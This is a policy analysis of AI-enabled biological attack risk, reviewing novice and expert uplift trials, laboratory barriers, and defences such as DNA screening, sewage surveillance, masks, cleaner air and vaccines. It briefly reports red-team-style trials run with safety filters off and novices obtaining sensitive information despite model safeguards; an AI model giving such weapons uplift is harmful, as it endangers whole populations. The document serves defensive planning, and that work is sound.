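States ran the large biological weapons programmes of the past. The Soviet Union had the biggest, which secretly employed tens of thousands of people after the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. CNAS (2024) considers states unlikely to launch a large biological attack soon, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists and cults have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with little success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody. The fear is that AI will give such groups the knowledge that once required a state programme.

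Much of the reasoning about cyber attack also applies to biological attack. Matching a fixed capability gets cheaper over time, nobody can recall an open-weight model, and defenders have to start each measure early enough to finish it before the threat arrives. Toner applies her adaptation buffer to biology too, and thinks it has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. But a biological attack still requires somebody to do the laboratory work, whereas a downloaded hacking model can carry out an attack itself.

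### How much AI helps

The largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work out five tasks on their own. Together the tasks imitated building a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

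AI did help people get further. On 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. Pooling the tasks, they estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its planners had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

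AI helps novices much more with problems they can solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. About 90 per cent of the novices reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

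Trained people may gain more from AI than untrained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic reported a 2026 trial in which 33 biologists with doctorate-level training planned a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plan was not fully workable. The most important question is whether AI helps experts in a laboratory, and no public trial seems to have tested this.

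Some developers now measure how much more help a new model gives than models that anyone can already download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam, a new model, helped a novice plan an attack more than Kimi K3 did. The sample was too small for a statistically significant result. Such comparisons can also miss a growing total, because each model may give only slightly more help than the one before.

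### What remains hard outside the computer

An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so even the few who finished did not have to do much of the work an attacker would. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes lack of skill as often a bigger barrier to untrained people than lack of knowledge.

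*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for hands-on skill as a significant but shrinking barrier. Laboratory automation reduces the manual work, and AI can help users troubleshoot failed experiments. States already have skilled staff, but they have more trouble hiding a large programme and keeping an infectious disease from spreading back to their own population.

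A failed attempt also sets a biological attacker back more than a cyber attacker. An AI agent can retry a break-in for a few dollars, but a failed experiment uses up weeks and materials, and may infect the person doing it. Several imperfect barriers can therefore stop a small group that would eventually have got through similar layers of software defenses.

### Is the threat overstated?

There is a fairly strong case for doubting that AI would enable novices to carry out a biological attack. Groups with more money and training have failed, and the best laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, argues that there is a gap between what tests of AI models measure and real-world risk. Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report on AI-enabled biological attack, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed",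 according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) replies that models can already guide motivated users through developing a weapon, but the laboratory evidence doesn't support so broad a claim about novices. The online essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* gives a better reply, arguing that AI will make experts dangerous first, so trials should study them. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001, sent before such models existed, on a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises five cases, published by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Trained people are evidently using AI for risky work, though these cases don't show that any of them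 meant harm.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's. Its result is a good reason not to claim that anyone with a laptop can make a pandemic, but it does little to justify delaying protection that takes years to build, especially protection that also works against natural disease.

### No patch for people

A software firm with early access to a powerful model can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to every customer. Biology has no equivalent, because learning of a new way to make people ill doesn't make anyone immune, and publishing the discovery may mainly help attackers. Vetted scientists can use an early model to design vaccines or treatments, but they still have to test them, manufacture them and get them to people. Defenders may gain an advantage in software by finding and removing nearly every flaw, but they can't count on that advantage in biology.

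Physical countermeasures are slow to build. The RAND report proposes nine layers of defence, and the hardest take more than four years, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Suppose a measure takes 48 months and open-weight models trail closed ones by five months in biology, as they roughly do in hacking. To finish before open-weight models gained the dangerous ability, a government would have to start 43 months before the first closed model had it. The government may have more than five months after that first model appears, because attackers also need time to gain laboratory skill, but waiting until then to start would be risky.

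### Losses that averages hide

A pathogen reproduces, so one release can spread through a whole population. The RAND report considers only events at least about ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. Planners can calculate an average yearly loss from such events, but that average is not very informative.

Suppose a biological attack that would cost $20 trillion has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The average loss is $20 billion a year, but there is a 97 per cent chance of no attack in 30 years. If the annual chance is actually 0.3 per cent, the average loss is $60 billion a year, but 30 years without an attack are still 91 per cent likely. A long quiet period therefore hardly helps a planner tell the two cases apart. A country can't learn which defences it needs from pandemics the way a bank can from small frauds, so it has to ask whether it could keep food, power and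 hospitals running through the worst plausible case.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that ransomware supports a large criminal economy, while biological weapons have no comparable business model. Defenders therefore face fewer attackers, but fear of losing money won't deter them. Companies also have less reason to pay for protection, because the public bears nearly all the harm.

### Screening DNA orders

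Laboratories can order custom DNA. Screening an order means that the supplier checks both the customer and the requested sequence. On November 5, 2026, the US government made screening compulsory for purchases by federally funded researchers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, until about October 11, 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The government put its standards agency, NIST, in charge of the system without giving it enough money to run it.

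NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the screening rules to buyers without federal funding. 王 quotes experts who add that the policy does not cover machines already in use or other ways of altering pathogens. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

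Wider coverage may take years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. AI may make recognition harder. Researchers have used protein-design software to produce variants that screening tools missed, though they then closed that gap. Screening can stop or delay a small group, but a state can avoid it by making its own DNA.

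### Detecting an outbreak early

Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. The US system covers about 42 per cent of the population and has given four to seven days' warning, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. But it tests mainly for known pathogens, so it could miss a new one. The alternative is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Grimm, in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, proposes spending up to $100 million a year to build a national system within two to three years. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose bringing the method to every US site within five years.

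*The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response* models the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19 and estimates that five days' earlier warning would reduce deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people, or by 51,000 in a country of 340 million. If a surveillance system cost $100 million a year and one such pandemic came in 30 years, each life saved would cost about $59,000. This assumes that the system gives five days' warning and that officials act on it.

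The most contagious diseases leave less time to respond. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and reports of symptoms. Environmental sampling detected new pathogens fastest, but its advantage disappeared when a disease spread very easily.

### Masks, clean air and vaccines

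Good masks protect people from an airborne disease even before anyone has identified it. A government could probably fill a stockpile in one to two years, but not in the middle of an outbreak, when every country wants the same masks. If a reusable mask with spare filters costs $50, equipping 20 million essential workers costs $1 billion. Someone also has to check the fit and store the masks near the people who need them.

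Cleaner indoor air protects people even before anyone knows an attack has happened. Schools and offices can use better ventilation, filters, or ultraviolet light that inactivates germs. Portable filters take months to install, while refitting buildings takes years. At $500 a classroom, filters for a million classrooms would cost $500 million, plus electricity and replacements. They would also reduce ordinary infections, but they do little against diseases that spread through food, insects or touch.

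Vaccines come later. Regulators approved the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the US government alone committed more than $10 billion to speed up their development and production. Governments have since set a target of 100 days. Reaching it would require factories, trial networks and research on related viruses, which take years to prepare and cost billions.

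Even if a vaccine is ready in 100 days, infections that double every ten days will have increased about a thousandfold by then. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling to every 20 days, infections will have increased only 32-fold. These measures therefore make a fast vaccine much more useful.

The lead times for masks and air are rough judgements, and their prices come from the examples above.

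| Hedge | Lead time | Cost | Against small groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | About a year for federally funded US buyers, until 2030 or later for most suppliers | No reliable total | Useful | Weak |
| Early detection | 2 to 5 years | Up to $100 million a year (Grimm) | Useful | Useful |
| Stockpiled masks | 1 to 2 years | $1 billion for 20 million workers | Useful | Useful |
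| Cleaner indoor air | Months for portable filters, years for buildings | $500 million for a million classrooms, much more for refits | Useful | Useful |
| Rapid vaccines | Years to prepare, then 100 days or more | Billions of dollars | Useful | Useful |

### How the split shifts

Biological defence needs earlier spending than cyber defence because it takes longer to build. In the worked example for cyber attack, broad hardening took 18 months, so it had to start before there were clear signs of spread. A government that wants new vaccine factories or cleaner buildings has to start while the evidence about AI is still mixed.

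More of the money should also go to measures that work no matter who attacks. Four of the five hedges in the table fit this description, and they also help against natural outbreaks, so a planner who is wrong about AI wastes much less. They can even deter a state from attacking, because an attack achieves less against a country that detects it early and recovers quickly. A smaller share should go to screening, which targets small groups, and to tracing the source of an outbreak, which mainly targets states. Tracing has been slow. The FBI took about seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters.

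The case for delaying spread is stronger as well. Delay remains fully valuable until the main defences work, which may take four years or more. Restrictions also burden fewer defenders, because few people need a model's most dangerous biological abilities, whereas every company has software to repair. Anthropic already withholds some biology research abilities from general users of its most capable model. Legitimate scientists lose some access, so Guerra proposes tiered access for them, based on how easily others could misuse the data.

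Toner's objection that controls on a fixed capability weaken over time still applies. A government can also control DNA and equipment, which are harder to copy than files, but it should use the delay to finish the physical defences.
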